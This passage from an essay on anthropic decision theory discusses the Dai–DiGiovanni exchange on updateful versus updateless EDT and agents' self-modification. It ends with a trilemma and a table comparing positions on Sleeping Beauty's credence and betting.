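Wei Dai raises a different worry in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent may expect its future self to act against its present preferences, but also to be better at working out what to do, so it doesn't want to commit to a specific policy now. It then has reason to turn itself into an updateless agent without indexical values. Dai expects this to be common, so that most agents at most times would be updateless, because they changed themselves, descended from agents that did, or were updateless from the start. He finds it strange that updating could be correct if almost no agents do it.

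DiGiovanni agrees that an agent in this position should change itself, but only with respect to the prior it has at that moment, which leaves its earlier updates in place. He isn't surprised that most agents would be updateless, since their predecessors bound them to be, but he says nobody bound him. Dai suggests that updating might be correct for agents with indexical values, and that we happen to be among the few who have them. He leaves open whether we should keep those values. He adds that people don't choose according to a fixed decision theory, so they can't settle the question by consulting one.

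The number of updateless agents is weak evidence about what an uncommitted agent should do. If nearly everyone had signed a contract to pay the predictor, that would give someone who hadn't signed no extra reason to pay. Dai's argument does show that updateful EDT often recommends that agents replace it. An agent able to change itself may therefore not follow the theory for long, but a theory can give correct advice to the agents who still follow it.

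The dispute is sharpest over evidence an agent had before it could commit to anything. For example, no one is first unsure whether she will exist and then learns that she does. DiGiovanni thinks appeals to sure losses make least sense here, because no earlier self could have wanted to bind the later one. A defender of updateless choice can answer that the prior is a standpoint for evaluating policies and needn't have been anyone's actual state of mind. DiGiovanni concedes that he can't refute someone who takes this as a basic principle, but he doesn't share it because he sees no reason to care about a world where the coin landed the other way if no such world exists.

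### Which views fit together

For an agent whose choices match across awakenings, these claims can't all be true:

- On waking, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3.
- If she is uncommitted, she should choose by EDT, using her present credences.
- Rational choices never combine to produce a certain loss that another policy would have avoided.

One can consistently hold any two of them. The table gives the main positions and what each has to accept.

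| Position | Waking credence in heads | How an uncommitted Beauty chooses | What its defenders must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiovanni's defence, with thirding | 1/3 | EDT with updated credences | Foreseeable losses when she can't commit |
| Thirding with updateless choice | 1/3 | The best policy under the prior | Her credence doesn't determine her bets |
| Christiano's view | None apart from her betting odds | EDT from the prior | No separate fact about what she should believe |
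| Double halving with EDT | 1/2 | EDT with updated credences | Losses when her choices are linked across different evidence |
| Thirding with CDT | 1/3 | CDT with updated credences | Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem |

Someone can therefore accept DiGiovanni's account of belief and still refuse the awakening bet, either by following CDT or by choosing from the prior. His arguments about evidence, values and existence concern only Beauty's credence. To show that she should take the bet, he must also claim that an uncommitted agent has no reason to act on a plan it would have made earlier. Likewise, Christiano could be right that she should refuse the bet even if her belief is more than the odds she accepts.
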